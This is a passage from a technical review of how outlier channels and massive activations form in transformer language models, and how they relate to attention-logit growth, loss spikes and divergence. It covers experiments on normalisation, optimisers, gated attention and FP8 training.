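At this setting, weight decay can't have caused the decline by shrinking the outlier's own weights, although those weights did shrink under much stronger decay. Decay also acts on the other matrices, including the ones that determine the inputs to the outlier's weights, so it may have caused the decline indirectly. McClendon and colleagues do not identify the cause.

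### Displacing an outlier

McClendon and colleagues tested whether a model restores an outlier after researchers remove it, which would be evidence that outliers are not just an accident of early training. They set the weights that write to the outlier to zero at every layer, or doubled them, and then trained the model for another 200 to 300 steps.

The outlier grew back after its weights were set to zero. When the weights were doubled during the declining phase, it shrank back towards its old size. Both happened with or without weight decay. Decay would have been too slow to matter, since even at the peak learning rate it removes only about 1.8% of a weight in 300 steps.

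A random channel with weights of equal norm responded less, but it also had a much smaller activation, so the weaker response does not by itself show that training protects the outlier in particular. McClendon and colleagues therefore compared two changes that raised the sink token's RMS by the same amount. One doubled the outlier alone, and the other enlarged the 16 biggest channels together.

Doubling the outlier distorted the direction of the token's vector 11 times as much as the other change did, but training removed similar shares of the excess RMS in the two cases (73% and 71%). Training therefore seems to regulate the token's overall size rather than the outlier specifically. The gradient theory predicts a lower limit on that size but no upper limit, so it does not explain why an enlarged vector shrinks back. The altered weights also write to the same channels at all other tokens,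 so ordinary tokens may have contributed to the response.

In another test, McClendon and colleagues removed large channels one at a time and multiplied the sink token's gradient by its RMS. The product stayed between 0.89 and 0.95 whichever channel they removed, so the outlier did not stand out from the other large channels. This is a weak test of the predicted $1/\mathrm{rms}$ relationship, because removing the outlier changed the RMS by only 5%.

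It remains unclear why some large channels survive to the end of training while others collapse. The gradients measured on Pythia-410M did not explain the difference. In reruns of the 70M and 160M Pythia models, the number of surviving channels was unrelated to how much attention the sink received. A surviving channel could even have a negative $\tilde G$ on text the model had not trained on. The displacement tests can't show why channels survive either, because they used a model in which other channels were still similar in size to the outlier. Fully trained Pythia models have a few isolated outliers and may respond differently.

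### Removing normalisation

He et al. did the most systematic earlier study of what affects outliers, mostly using 130-million-parameter models trained on computer code. They first tested whether LayerNorm's learned gains and biases cause outliers. But outliers also formed with RMSNorm, both with and without learned weights, and the version without them produced the highest kurtosis of all. Outliers appeared in both pre-norm and post-norm models.

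He and colleagues then removed the normalisation at the input of each block. Because normalisation helps to keep training stable, they had to replace that benefit in other ways. Their Outlier Protected block uses QK normalisation to limit the attention logits, and it shrinks what each block adds to the residual stream by a factor $\beta<1$:

$$h_\ell=h_{\ell-1}+\beta F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

The new block made outliers much smaller without hurting quality. At 100 million parameters, perplexity was 18.9 with the new block and 19.1 with the standard design, and the two tied at 320 million and 1.2 billion. In 7-billion-parameter models trained on 6 billion tokens, average kurtosis passed 600 with the standard design but stayed below 10 with the new block, at almost the same loss. When a 1.2-billion-parameter model was trained on 90 billion tokens, kurtosis stayed at least ten times lower than with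 the standard design throughout, so the new block did more than delay the outliers.

He and colleagues changed one factor at a time and trained each version with three random seeds. All the versions learned at similar speeds.

| Normalisation in each block | Block output shrunk by $\beta$ | Peak kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm | No | 131.8 ± 21.2 |
| Standard pre-norm | Yes | 46.4 ± 14.0 |
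| Standard pre-norm plus QK normalisation | Yes | 12.7 ± 10.2 |
| Only before the query and key weights | Yes | 64.0 ± 49.5 |
| Before the query and key weights, plus QK normalisation | Yes | 2.5 ± 0.9 |
| QK normalisation only (Outlier Protected) | Yes | 4.3 ± 1.5 |

Adding QK normalisation to the version in the fourth row cut the average kurtosis from 64.0 to 2.5, though the results without it varied widely between seeds. Removing the other normalisation layers lowered kurtosis further, but did not produce low kurtosis without QK normalisation. QK normalisation alone does not prevent massive activations, since Qwen3 models use it and still develop them.

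QK normalisation also kept the new design stable. Without it or a similar limit, attention in the unnormalised 130-million-parameter model collapsed onto single tokens, and training failed. He et al. compared learning speed and outright failures but did not count loss spikes. The new block changes so much at once that a drop in spikes could not have been attributed to the smaller outliers.

### Changing the learning rate and the optimiser

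Lower learning rates produce smaller outliers. In the 130-million-parameter models, cutting the maximum learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0003 reduced kurtosis without slowing learning. Wortsman and colleagues showed that high learning rates also make training less stable. Runs with higher learning rates could therefore have both larger outliers and more loss spikes without either causing the other.

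Increasing Adam's constant $\epsilon$ also shrinks outliers. A larger $\epsilon$ limits the boost Adam gives to weights with small gradients. In the small models, kurtosis fell steadily as $\epsilon$ rose from $10^{-6}$ to $3\times10^{-4}$, and only the highest value noticeably hurt training. In the 7-billion-parameter model, an $\epsilon$ of $10^{-5}$ brought peak kurtosis below 10 but slowed learning significantly.

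The optimiser SOAP uses gradient statistics to choose a rotation, runs Adam in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the update back. This largely removes the special status of individual channels. Kurtosis was far lower with SOAP than with ordinary Adam, even in standard pre-norm models. He et al. also compared Adam with plain SGD on an image-classification task. Both learned equally fast, which avoided the difference in speed that complicated Caples and Neuhaus's comparison, and Adam again produced larger outliers.

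He and colleagues then trained 125-million-parameter models on about 12 billion tokens, adding several changes one after another. Each row in the table keeps the changes above it, except that the SOAP runs use the original $\epsilon$.

| Training settings | Standard: kurtosis | Standard: perplexity | Standard: 8-bit perplexity | Protected: kurtosis | Protected: perplexity | Protected: 8-bit perplexity |
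|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 25.6 | 16.00 | 63.4 | 3.6 | 15.64 | 16.01 |
| No dropout | 46.7 | 15.53 | 105.9 | 7.1 | 15.15 | 15.78 |
| Higher learning rate | 61.4 | 15.40 | 59.0 | 12.0 | 14.96 | 15.60 |
| Larger $\epsilon$ | 43.6 | 15.19 | 216.2 | 6.0 | 14.89 | 15.62 |
| SOAP instead of Adam | 5.1 | 14.80 | 16.43 | 1.2 | 14.71 | 14.87 |

Removing dropout (which randomly switches off parts of the network during training) and raising the learning rate both improved the models but also increased kurtosis. The SOAP results suggest that better models don't need larger outliers, because the SOAP runs had the lowest perplexity and very low kurtosis.

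He et al. offer a partial explanation for the effects of these settings. If an update changes an activation from $x$ to $x+\Delta$, the change in the fourth moment has a part linear in $\Delta$, which can be positive or negative, and a quadratic part, which is never negative. In standard models trained without momentum, the quadratic part accounted for most of the growth. A lower learning rate, a larger $\epsilon$ and SOAP all reduced the quadratic part. With momentum, the linear part dominated instead, so the explanation does not apply directly to ordinary training.

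They also link outliers to how similar the vectors of different tokens become. If the vectors of $n$ tokens all have the same length, their argument implies that

$$\mathrm{Kurt}\;\le\;d\cdot\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{s,t}\cos^2\theta_{st}$$

where $\theta_{st}$ is the angle between the vectors of tokens $s$ and $t$. In a model with 2,048 channels, a kurtosis of 1,000 therefore requires a mean squared cosine of at least 0.49. In the most extreme layer of a standard 1.2-billion-parameter model, kurtosis rose above 1,000 and the average similarity above 0.8.

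Similarity between tokens makes large outliers possible but doesn't guarantee them. With SOAP, tokens became more similar than with Adam, yet kurtosis stayed lower. The strong correlation between similarity and kurtosis in Adam-trained models therefore doesn't show that one causes the other.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea on a larger scale in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training*. McClendon and colleagues report that the team replaced Adam with an optimiser chosen to avoid favouring particular channels, and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens without the usual outliers. That is more than three times as much text as Pythia was trained on, so long training does not inevitably produce outliers. A new optimiser also changes the size and direction of every update, so any difference in loss spikes could come from those changes instead of from the missing outliers.

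### Attention gates and loss spikes

Gated attention provides the clearest case in which outliers and loss spikes both decreased. It multiplies a head's output $y_t$ by factors between 0 and 1 that depend on the current token:

$$\tilde y_t=\sigma(W_gx_t)\odot y_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the token's vector, $W_g$ is a learned matrix, $\sigma$ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Like the token-dependent scaling that Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested, the gate can reduce a head's output to near zero without an attention sink.

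*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) tested the gate in models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, with a maximum learning rate of 0.0045 and large batches. The gated models had narrower feed-forward blocks to keep the number of parameters the same. Gating greatly reduced loss spikes, and the gated models improved noticeably when the maximum learning rate was raised.

Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, measured the outliers in 1-billion-parameter models released with that work. The largest activation they saw was 17,536 without the gate and 378 with it. They also trained two versions of Pythia-410M on 15 billion tokens, again with narrower feed-forward blocks in the gated version:

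| Measure at the end of training | Without gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attention on the first token | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| First token's value gradient, relative to other tokens | 25.4 | 5.7 |
| Largest activation, averaged over layers | 320.0 | 67.4 |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 29.53 | 27.99 |
| Average accuracy on eight tasks | 44.96% | 46.06% |

The average largest activation grew from 8.7 to 320.0 over 56 checkpoints in the ungated model but never exceeded 69.4 in the gated model. The gate therefore prevented most of the growth instead of reversing it later.

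Part of the effect probably comes through the gradients. The gate shrinks each later token's contribution to the gradient at the first token's value vector. To isolate this, Kim and colleagues held the attention weights and the incoming gradients fixed and recalculated that gradient as if the gate were fully open, and it became several times larger in most layers. This fits the V-scale experiments, in which smaller gradients through the value vectors also led to smaller massive activations.

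These results don't show that smaller outliers made training more stable, because the gate also adds a non-linear step to attention, changes the size of each head's output, weakens the sinks and alters the gradients. Any of these changes could reduce loss spikes. Counting spikes in models where massive activations shrink but sinks remain would be more informative. One candidate is the model that Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained with extra output normalisation, though that normalisation could itself affect stability.

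Kim and colleagues give one example of outliers making gradient descent harder. They trained linear classifiers to predict the next token from the vectors at each layer of the 1-billion-parameter models. In layers with massive activations, classifiers for the ungated model did worse than uniform guessing. Rescaling every channel to a similar size removed most of the gap, so the vectors contained the information, but the classifiers had trouble learning from it. The model's own blocks might face a milder version of this problem, since normalisation limits an outlier's size but not its ratio to other channels.

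Loss spikes have also become rarer after a change with no known effect on outliers. In *Knocking-Heads Attention*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) passed the value vectors of every head through the same small network before attention averaged them. They tested this on a model with 6.1 billion parameters, about 1 billion of them active for each token, trained on 1 trillion tokens. The modified model had far fewer loss spikes in the first half of training than the unmodified one, which had numerous spikes, and its loss was about 0.015 lower in the second half.

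Both of these models used QK normalisation, so runaway attention logits probably don't explain the difference. Zhou and colleagues suggest that sharing a network across heads acts as regularisation, but they did not test this or measure outliers. Their change and the attention gate both affect the path through the value vectors, where sinks collect large gradients. Measuring the first token's gradients and activations in the two models would show whether spikes became rarer because the outliers shrank, because the gradients shrank, or for some other reason.

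## Attention-logit growth and its relation to outlier channels

Attention logits that grow too large can make a training run diverge. Most of the experimental evidence points to the query and key weights as the cause of this growth. Outlier channels in the residual stream could contribute, since attention blocks take the stream as input, but they can raise a logit only through those weights. QK normalisation, lower learning rates for the query and key weights, and cleaner gradients for them can all stop the growth without directly changing the residual stream.

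### How an outlier enters a logit

Let $n_j$ be the vector of token $j$ after RMSNorm but before the learned gains, and let $w_c$ be the column of key weights that reads channel $c$. The key is a sum over channels, so the attention logit is too:

$$k_j=\sum_c\gamma_c\,n_{j,c}\,w_c,\qquad z_{ij}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\sum_c\gamma_c\,n_{j,c}\,(q_i\cdot w_c)$$

If channel $m$ dominates the token, $n_{j,m}$ approaches $\sqrt d$ in size and the other values approach zero. For a positive outlier, this leaves

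$$z_{ij}\approx\gamma_m\sqrt{\frac{d}{d_h}}\,(q_i\cdot w_m)$$

Once an outlier channel dominates the vector, increasing its original magnitude from 2,000 to 20,000 barely changes the logit. The logit then depends mainly on the gain, the query and one column of key weights.

In a model of width 4,096 with 128-dimensional heads, the normalised outlier is 64 and the square root in the formula is about 5.66. Suppose the gain is 1, every entry of the query has size 1 and every entry of $w_m$ has size 0.02. If all the signs match, $q_i\cdot w_m$ is 2.56 and the outlier contributes 14.5 to the logit. An ordinary channel with a normalised value of 1 would contribute at most 0.23. Small changes to the example make a large difference:

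| Change to the example | Outlier's contribution to the logit |
|---|---|
| None | 14.5 |
| Gain of 0.1 | 1.4 |
| Signs of query and key weights unrelated | Typically 1.3 in either direction |
| Key column perpendicular to the query | 0 |
| Key weights 10 times larger | 145 |
| Query and key weights both 10 times larger | 1,450 |

Two outliers' contributions to an attention logit can also cancel. The largest activations in LLaMA2-7B become about 55 and −32 after normalisation with gains of 1. Their contributions then cancel whenever the query's dot product with the key-matrix column for the second outlier is 55/32 times its dot product with the column for the first.

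An outlier doesn't make the key longer than usual, either. A token dominated by one channel of size 64 has the same total length as a token with 4,096 channels of size 1, so random key weights would give both tokens keys of the same typical length. But the outlier token's key depends almost entirely on one column of weights, which makes it less sensitive to a single step of the optimiser. If Adam moves every key weight by $\eta$ in the most damaging direction, each entry of the key changes by up to 64$\eta$ for the outlier token and up to 4,096$\eta$ for the other. The outlier could still have more influence over many steps, because a sink token's vector is nearly the same in every text and the steps can keep pushing in the same direction.

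The effect on attention also depends on how many tokens share the outlier. If a channel is equally large at every token, its contribution to the keys adds the same amount to all of a query's logits, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. Its contribution to the queries is a constant vector that can favour some keys over others. A massive activation at one token raises or lowers only the logits towards that token. The logits need not be large even when this creates an attention sink, and in LLaMA2-7B they were only slightly positive.

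### Logit growth in small models

Dehghani and colleagues found that attention logits grew when they trained a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, and they stopped the growth with QK normalisation. Wortsman and colleagues then reproduced the problem in much smaller language models by raising the learning rate. Larger models diverged at lower learning rates without QK normalisation, but a 1.2-billion-parameter model that used it trained successfully at a learning rate of 0.3, hundreds of times higher than usual.

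The logits grew because the queries and keys became longer, not because they became better aligned. Wortsman and colleagues suggest that the cause is the logit's quadratic dependence on the weights. Multiplying the query and key weights by a factor $a$ gives

$$\frac{(aW_Qx_i)\cdot(aW_Kx_j)}{\sqrt{d_h}}=a^2z_{ij}$$

For fixed inputs, multiplying the query and key weights by $a$ multiplies the attention logits by $a^2$, whereas multiplying an ordinary weight matrix by $a$ multiplies its output only by $a$. This suggests the hypothesis that if all the weights in a network grow at a similar rate, the attention logits should be the first values to become dangerously large, even without an outlier channel.

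Several simpler explanations for the logit growth failed. Logits still grew when Wortsman and colleagues replaced the softmax with a squared ReLU, which does not force attention weights to sum to one. Dividing the logits by $d_h$ instead of $\sqrt{d_h}$ did not remove the need for QK normalisation either, perhaps because the query and key weights can grow to offset any fixed divisor.

In experiments by Wortsman and colleagues, every run whose largest attention logit exceeded 10,000 diverged. They fitted a curve to the largest logit at step 2,000 in models of different sizes, and predicted that a 4.8-billion-parameter model would exceed that value at a learning rate of 0.01. When they trained the model, it diverged, and its largest logit was close to the prediction.

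A high learning rate affects the whole network, so these runs alone could not show that the logits caused the damage. Wortsman and colleagues rescaled the queries and keys of a 10-million-parameter model to set the largest logit to chosen values. The loss worsened when the largest logit was around 1,000, and at 10,000 it was higher than that of a model with no attention or feed-forward blocks. Large logits can therefore raise the loss without any change in the learning rate.

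In Wortsman and colleagues' models, the largest logits were usually in the first block. Massive activations tend to form deeper, from layer 2 in LLaMA2-7B and in layer 7 of Qwen3-4B. If Wortsman and colleagues' models were similar, their largest logits arose in an earlier layer than any massive activation. Outliers in the embeddings, like those Merrill found in OLMo 7B 0724, could still have contributed to the large logits.

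### Normalising heads together or separately

Without learned gains, QK normalisation gives each head's queries and keys a length of $\sqrt{d_h}$, so no logit can exceed $\sqrt{d_h}$, or 11.3 for a 128-dimensional head. An outlier channel can still pull a key towards a particular direction, but it cannot increase the key's length.

An attention-logit limit of 11.3 is high enough for an attention sink. If the logit for the first token is 11.3 and the other 4,095 tokens in a text have logits of zero, the first token receives about 95% of the attention. This helps explain why the Qwen3 models have both QK normalisation and massive activations.

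The limit is much looser if a model normalises all the heads in a layer together, as OLMo 3 does. With $H$ heads, the combined query and key each have length $\sqrt{Hd_h}$, and one head could hold nearly all of it:

$$|z_{ij}|\le\frac{\sqrt{Hd_h}\,\sqrt{Hd_h}}{\sqrt{d_h}}=H\sqrt{d_h}$$

For 32 heads of dimension 128, attention logits can reach a magnitude of 362 when queries and keys are normalised across all heads together, compared with 11.3 when each head is normalised separately. Learned gains can raise or lower both limits. One head can dominate under joint normalisation for the same reason that an outlier channel can dominate under RMSNorm, because both methods fix only the vector's total length.

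This appears to explain why a few heads came to dominate in the *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report*. The developers compared matched models trained with AdamW and Muon, then changed only the normalisation. Logits also grew in the standard architecture when it was trained with Muon, so the new architecture was not the cause. Normalising each head separately limited both the logits and the sizes of the queries and keys.

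The developers blame the combination of joint normalisation with Muon, whose update couples the heads, so the experiment doesn't imply that joint normalisation fails under AdamW. Wortsman and colleagues, who used AdamW, found only a slight advantage in normalising heads separately. The developers kept joint normalisation in their main 5.73-trillion-token run to allow a fair comparison with OLMo 3 7B. Their model finished with a lower loss than OLMo 3 7B, so the instability evidently didn't prevent successful training.

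### Limiting how fast logits change

Another approach is to control how much each training step changes the logits. If $Q$ and $K$ are matrices of queries and keys, Anson and Aitchison (2025), in *Controlling changes to attention logits*, start from the approximation

$$\Delta Z\approx\frac{Q(\Delta K)^{\top}+(\Delta Q)K^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

Large queries amplify every change to the keys, and large keys amplify every change to the queries. Adam and Muon take steps of roughly fixed size, so they do not compensate as the weights grow. Anson and Aitchison therefore make the learning rate of the query weights inversely proportional to the norm of the key weights, and vice versa. If both learning rates have the same constant $c$ and $D$ is the largest size of an update before the learning rate, the largest possible change for inputs of length 1 is then

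$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\left(2cD+\frac{c^2D^2}{\|W_Q\|\,\|W_K\|}\right)$$

This stays bounded as the weights grow, as long as neither norm approaches zero. After RMSNorm, the inputs have length $\sqrt d$ instead of 1, which multiplies the limit by $d$. The limit holds for inputs in every direction, whether one outlier channel dominates the vector or its magnitude is spread evenly across all channels.

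Anson and Aitchison tested the method, QuacK, on models of about 1 billion parameters. At a high learning rate of 0.03, giving the query and key weights a lower, fixed learning rate was enough to stabilise training. QuacK did better than this fixed reduction and nearly as well as QK normalisation, while training about 10% faster. It also outperformed QK-Clip, the Kimi K2 developers' method of shrinking query and key weights when a logit passes a threshold.

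This strengthens the evidence that the query and key weights cause the instability, because every other part of the network kept its high learning rate. But each run lasted only 5,000 steps, or just under 1 billion tokens. Pythia-12B's last-layer outliers were not yet numerous at that point, so the experiment can't rule out a role for outliers that develop later.

### Rounding errors that reach the query weights

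Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *One QK Channel, Many Sources*, tested whether numerical errors in different parts of a network cause the same failure. The "channel" in their title, called the query-key route here, is a route to failure through the query and key weights, not a coordinate of the residual stream.

Xie and colleagues started from a collapse that Qiu and Yao had reported in a small GPT-2 model. FlashAttention, a widely used way of computing attention, processes a text in blocks and carries running totals from one block to the next. Standard versions keep those totals in FP32. When Xie and colleagues stored them in BF16 instead, all six runs collapsed between steps 700 and 1,400. Two runs with FP32 totals were still stable at step 4,900, and a third was stable when they stopped it at step 103,400. Standard BF16 attention also remained stable, so the result does not show that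 BF16 training is unstable in general.

They define a collapsed run as one whose loss rises at least 1.5 above its previous minimum and never falls back to within 0.75 of it. These failures are therefore divergences, not loss spikes. All the main runs also used zero weight decay, which removes one of the usual restraints on weight growth.

Before the loss rose, the largest singular value of the query weights ran away. This value is the most that a matrix can stretch any input. To find out which weights carried the damage, Xie and colleagues calculated the gradients twice at each step, with and without the fault. They then gave one part of the network the clean gradients and left the faulty ones everywhere else. In four architectures, the results were:

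| Weights given clean gradients | Runs that collapsed |
|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 |
| Query and key | 0 of 8 |
| Feed-forward | 7 of 8 |

The remaining run with clean feed-forward gradients stalled at a loss of 4.50, well above the 3.23 to 3.88 of the runs with clean query and key gradients. Some of those runs were short, ending by step 3,400 in the plain GPT-2 model, but the same fault normally made that model's training fail by step 1,400.

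Xie and colleagues then restored accurate attention and instead rounded the gradients of chosen weights to a 4-bit grid. When they rounded only the feed-forward gradients or only the value gradients, all four runs collapsed after the same growth in the query weights. Adding QK normalisation to each head prevented all four collapses, even though the rounding continued. When they rounded the query and key gradients, attention logits reached 1.73 million.

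The outcome also depended on the number of processors, which changed the amount of distinct text per step. With eight processors instead of two, the query weights still grew uncontrollably in the runs tested, but the loss did not collapse within 20,000 steps.

An outlier channel would be most likely to play a part in the feed-forward experiment. Feed-forward blocks write to the residual stream, so a rounding error in one could enlarge a channel that the query weights then read. Xie and colleagues tracked the weights and logits instead of individual channels, so their data cannot confirm this.

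Whether the rounding error kept the same sign mattered more than its size. When Xie and colleagues injected the original error from the attention fault into the gradients, all five runs collapsed. Halving the error did not prevent collapse. When they randomised the signs of its entries without changing their sizes, none of four runs collapsed. Choosing one random sign per head at each step also prevented collapse.

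A small error can therefore add up over many steps if its sign persists, much as a weak but steady gradient can enlarge an outlier channel under Adam. The two processes differ, however, because the fault also caused collapse with SGD, which produced almost no outlier channels in earlier experiments. All three SGD runs with the fault collapsed, while the three matching runs without it did not. If SGD also produced almost no outlier channels here, the query weights grew uncontrollably without them. The comparison is tentative because the SGD models without the fault were still poorly trained when the runs ended, with losses of 4.59 to 5.65.

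At each step, Xie and colleagues found the three directions in which the query and key weights were strongest, removed the part of the update that would have strengthened those directions, and rescaled the rest to the update's original size. In a control experiment, they removed an equally large part of the update from other directions.

| Treatment | Largest singular value of query weights | Runs that collapsed |
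|---|---|---|
| Leading directions removed | 11.1 to 15.4 | 0 of 4 |
| Other directions removed | 237 to 491 | 2 of 4 |

The two surviving control runs had the same runaway weights, and four new runs of that type on a longer schedule all collapsed. Shrinking the whole update without removing any direction also did not help.

Removing growth in the strongest directions kept the largest singular value low, which the procedure does nearly by design. It also prevented collapse, which is more informative because it shows that growth in a few directions of the weights helps to cause the failure. Those directions don't have to line up with outlier channels, since a direction in the query weights can combine many channels.

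Large weights are harmless if something else limits the logits. In one 200,000-step run with QK normalisation, the largest singular value reached 65 and the model did not collapse. Many runs without this normalisation had failed at smaller values.

Limiting the logits in the forward pass was not enough to prevent collapse. Xie and colleagues waited until the logits had become large, then applied a smooth cap of 30, and all four runs recovered. When they used the same capped logits but left out the cap's shrinking effect on the gradients, all four runs collapsed. In this setting, at least, the failure depended on the gradients that reached the queries and keys, not only on the attention weights.

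### Very large logits without failure

Training does not always fail at the same logit value. Xie and colleagues built a monitor that switches on QK normalisation when an average of each query's largest logit passes 30. In a run with no deliberate fault and no protection, the average passed 30 but training did not collapse. The final validation loss was 3.60, compared with 3.37 in a run where the monitor could switch on normalisation. The large logits may therefore have slowed learning, though each figure comes from a single run.

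In a more extreme example, Li (2026), in *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon*, trained GPT-2 small with Muon and the error-prone version of BF16 attention. In one of two runs, a cap removed the part of each update that would most directly enlarge a head's queries or keys. The table tracks the most extreme monitored head in the capped run. Ties are all logits within 0.001 of the largest for the same query, including the largest itself.

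| Step | Largest logit, capped run | Average ties per query, capped run | Loss, capped run | Loss, uncapped run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 209 | 1.91 | 3.13 | 3.03 |
| 70,000 | 1,144 | 6.54 | 3.11 | 3.33 |
| 80,000 | 24,064 | 1.60 | 3.04 | 3.50 |
| 86,000 | 27,264 | 1.39 | 3.00 | About 3.55 |
| 100,000 | 11,136 | 1.23 | 3.11 | 3.76 |
| 120,000 | 2,272 | 1.16 | 2.94 | 5.18 |

The cap did not keep the logits small, because it blocks only the direct, first-order part of their growth. One head's logits went far beyond 10,000, the level at which all of Wortsman and colleagues' runs had diverged, yet the loss kept falling. The two results are compatible if one extreme head among 144 disrupts training less than large logits throughout a model.

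Near-ties for the largest attention logit may be more dangerous than large logits alone. Li, following Qiu and Yao, explains that this version of attention makes biased rounding errors when several logits in the same row are almost equal to the largest. These near-ties were most common at step 70,000, about when the uncapped run began to fail. By the time the logits peaked, most queries had one logit clearly larger than the rest.

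Li also offers a way to connect logits to the residual stream. If $K_X$ is the average of $xx^{\top}$ over the input vectors of a layer, the corresponding average for a head's queries is

$$K_Q=W_QK_XW_Q^{\top}$$

Let $\lambda_Q$ be the largest eigenvalue of $K_Q$, which measures how large the queries are along their main direction. If a channel with root-mean-square value $s_m$ varies independently of the others, $\lambda_Q$ is at least $s_m^2\|u_m\|^2$, where $u_m$ is the column of query weights that multiplies it. If the channel is 64 at every token, the factor $s_m^2$ is 4,096. If it is 64 at one token in 2,048 and zero elsewhere, the factor is only 2. An outlier channel that is large throughout the text can therefore dominate $\lambda_Q$, while a massive activation at the first token hardly affects it.

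Li presents $\sqrt{\lambda_Q\lambda_K}/\sqrt{d_h}$, where $\lambda_K$ is the same measure for the keys, as an upper limit on the logits. It is better read as an estimate of how large a typical strong logit might be, because both eigenvalues are averages over tokens and individual tokens can exceed them. At step 86,000 the formula gives about 14,500, roughly half the largest logit that Li measured. Li describes the layer inputs as having a few dominant directions but does not identify these directions with particular channels.

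Limiting logits does not reliably improve a model that is already trained. Das, Verma and Mishra (2026), in *Muon-RT*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several optimisers. Adding QK-Clip to Muon without momentum raised accuracy on a tool-use task from 69.1% to 73.2%, but adding it to their own optimiser lowered accuracy from 74.2% to 66.0%. The effect evidently depends on the optimiser, and these short fine-tuning runs are weak evidence about stability in pretraining.

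### Do outliers or logits grow first?

None of these experiments tracked both outlier channels and attention logits as a run failed. Guo and colleagues came closest with OLMo 7B 0424, but they measured the length of the first token's vector instead of individual channels, and their published curves don't establish whether that length or the logits began to grow first.

Limiting logits may shrink outliers, since adding QK normalisation lowered kurtosis in He and colleagues' models. But QK normalisation also changes the gradients and the direction of learning, so smaller logits may not be the only reason kurtosis fell. Showing the reverse, that smaller outliers lead to smaller logits, would require a model that suppresses outliers without directly altering its queries and keys.

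Researchers could test both with little compute on Xie and colleagues' GPT-2 model. It collapses within 1,400 steps, so they could record the max-to-median ratio and the largest logit at every step to see which rises first. They could then repeat the run with an extra normalisation on each block's output, which greatly reduced massive activations in Sun, Canziani and colleagues' models. If the logits still grew uncontrollably at the same point in training, outlier channels would be an unlikely cause of this particular collapse.

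## Low-precision experiments on outliers and divergence

Experiments in 8-bit arithmetic give the most direct evidence that outliers can make training diverge, because researchers can train the same model twice and change only the number format. In several such comparisons, the 8-bit run diverged while the BF16 run remained stable. However, most of the outliers were inside feed-forward blocks, and some of the failures did not require outliers.

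### Sudden outliers in FP8

The usual FP8 format for weights and activations is E4M3, which has four exponent bits, three fraction bits and a largest value of 448. It is a floating-point format, so its steps are finer for small numbers, unlike the evenly spaced steps of 8-bit integers. With the right scale, it keeps its full relative precision for values as small as 1/28,672 of the largest. A steady outlier 1,000 times the median therefore reduces the precision of the other values very little.

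Finding the largest value in a tensor before converting it takes an extra pass over the data, so many FP8 systems use delayed scaling, which sets the conversion scale from the largest values in recent steps. If the recent maximum was 100, the system maps 100 to 448. A new value of 1,000 is then clipped to 448, which converts back to 100, an error of 90%. With delayed scaling, an outlier that appears suddenly is therefore much more harmful than one that is always there.

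In *Scaling FP8 training to trillion-token LLMs*, Fishman, Chmiel and colleagues (2024) trained LLaMA2-7B in FP8 with delayed scaling. The loss diverged after about 220 billion tokens, while the matching BF16 run stayed stable. Early in training, the largest activation in each layer was steady from step to step, but sporadic outliers appeared after about 200 billion tokens. Earlier tests of FP8 had stopped at 100 billion tokens, too soon to see them.

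Fishman and colleagues then kept one tensor, the output of the SwiGLU activation function, in BF16, and the run no longer diverged. This change stops FP8 from clipping and rounding outliers but doesn't stop them from forming, so the failure must have depended on how FP8 represented that tensor. Giving each part of the tensor its own scale also prevented the divergence, and the resulting model matched the BF16 model on benchmarks.

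These outliers are in the hidden layer of a feed-forward block, where SwiGLU acts, and not in the channels. The coordinates of that layer are called units here. A huge unit can still enlarge a channel through the block's output matrix, which is how SwiGLU amplified massive activations in Sun, Canziani and colleagues' models. But the two kinds of outlier probably develop differently, because the first token's vector in Pythia was already long by 2.1 billion training tokens, while the FP8 outliers appeared after about a hundred times as much text.

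### Why SwiGLU's weights align

Each SwiGLU unit has two weight vectors, $w_1$ and $w_2$. For an input $x$, its output is

$$u=(w_1\cdot x)\,(w_2\cdot x)\,\sigma(w_2\cdot x)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which rises from 0 to 1. When $w_2\cdot x$ is large, the sigmoid is close to 1 and the output is the product of the two dot products. If the weight vectors are unrelated, both dot products are rarely large for the same input. If the vectors are equal, the output is close to $(w_1\cdot x)^2$, so one large dot product is enough.

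Weight decay encourages this alignment. For an input of length 1, a unit can output 100 by multiplying dot products of 10 and 10 or of 1 and 100. The squared lengths of the shortest weight vectors that produce these dot products add up to 200 in the first case and 10,001 in the second. Weight decay penalises squared length, so it favours two equal vectors.

For a more formal argument, Fishman and colleagues add the penalty $\frac{\mu}{2}(\|w_1\|^2+\|w_2\|^2)$ to the loss and consider a point where the total gradient is zero. Let $\delta_n$ be the derivative of the loss on example $n$ with respect to the unit's output. If the sigmoid is saturated, its slope is close to zero, and the two gradient equations reduce to

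$$w_1=Aw_2,\qquad w_2=Aw_1,\qquad A=-\frac1\mu\sum_n\delta_n\,\sigma(w_2\cdot x_n)\,x_nx_n^{\top}$$

It follows that $w_1=A^2w_1$, and they conclude that $w_1=w_2$ or $w_1=-w_2$. However, adding and subtracting the two equations reveals another possibility:

$$A(w_1+w_2)=w_1+w_2,\qquad A(w_1-w_2)=-(w_1-w_2)$$

The vectors can be unaligned if $A$ has both 1 and −1 as eigenvalues. For example, if $A$ keeps the first coordinate and flips the sign of the second, the perpendicular vectors $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ satisfy both equations. The argument therefore makes alignment plausible but does not prove it.

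Its assumptions also hold only loosely. In the trained model's outlier unit, $|w_2\cdot x|$ exceeded 1 for about 99% of tokens. But the sigmoid's slope at 1 is still 0.20, against a maximum of 0.25, so exceeding 1 is weak evidence of saturation.

The measurements are more convincing than the proof. In one outlier unit, the correlation between the two weight vectors was low early in training and rose sharply between 125 and 210 billion tokens. As it rose, the vectors grew longer and the FP8 loss began to worsen. Other units developed strong negative correlations, which match the case $w_1=-w_2$.

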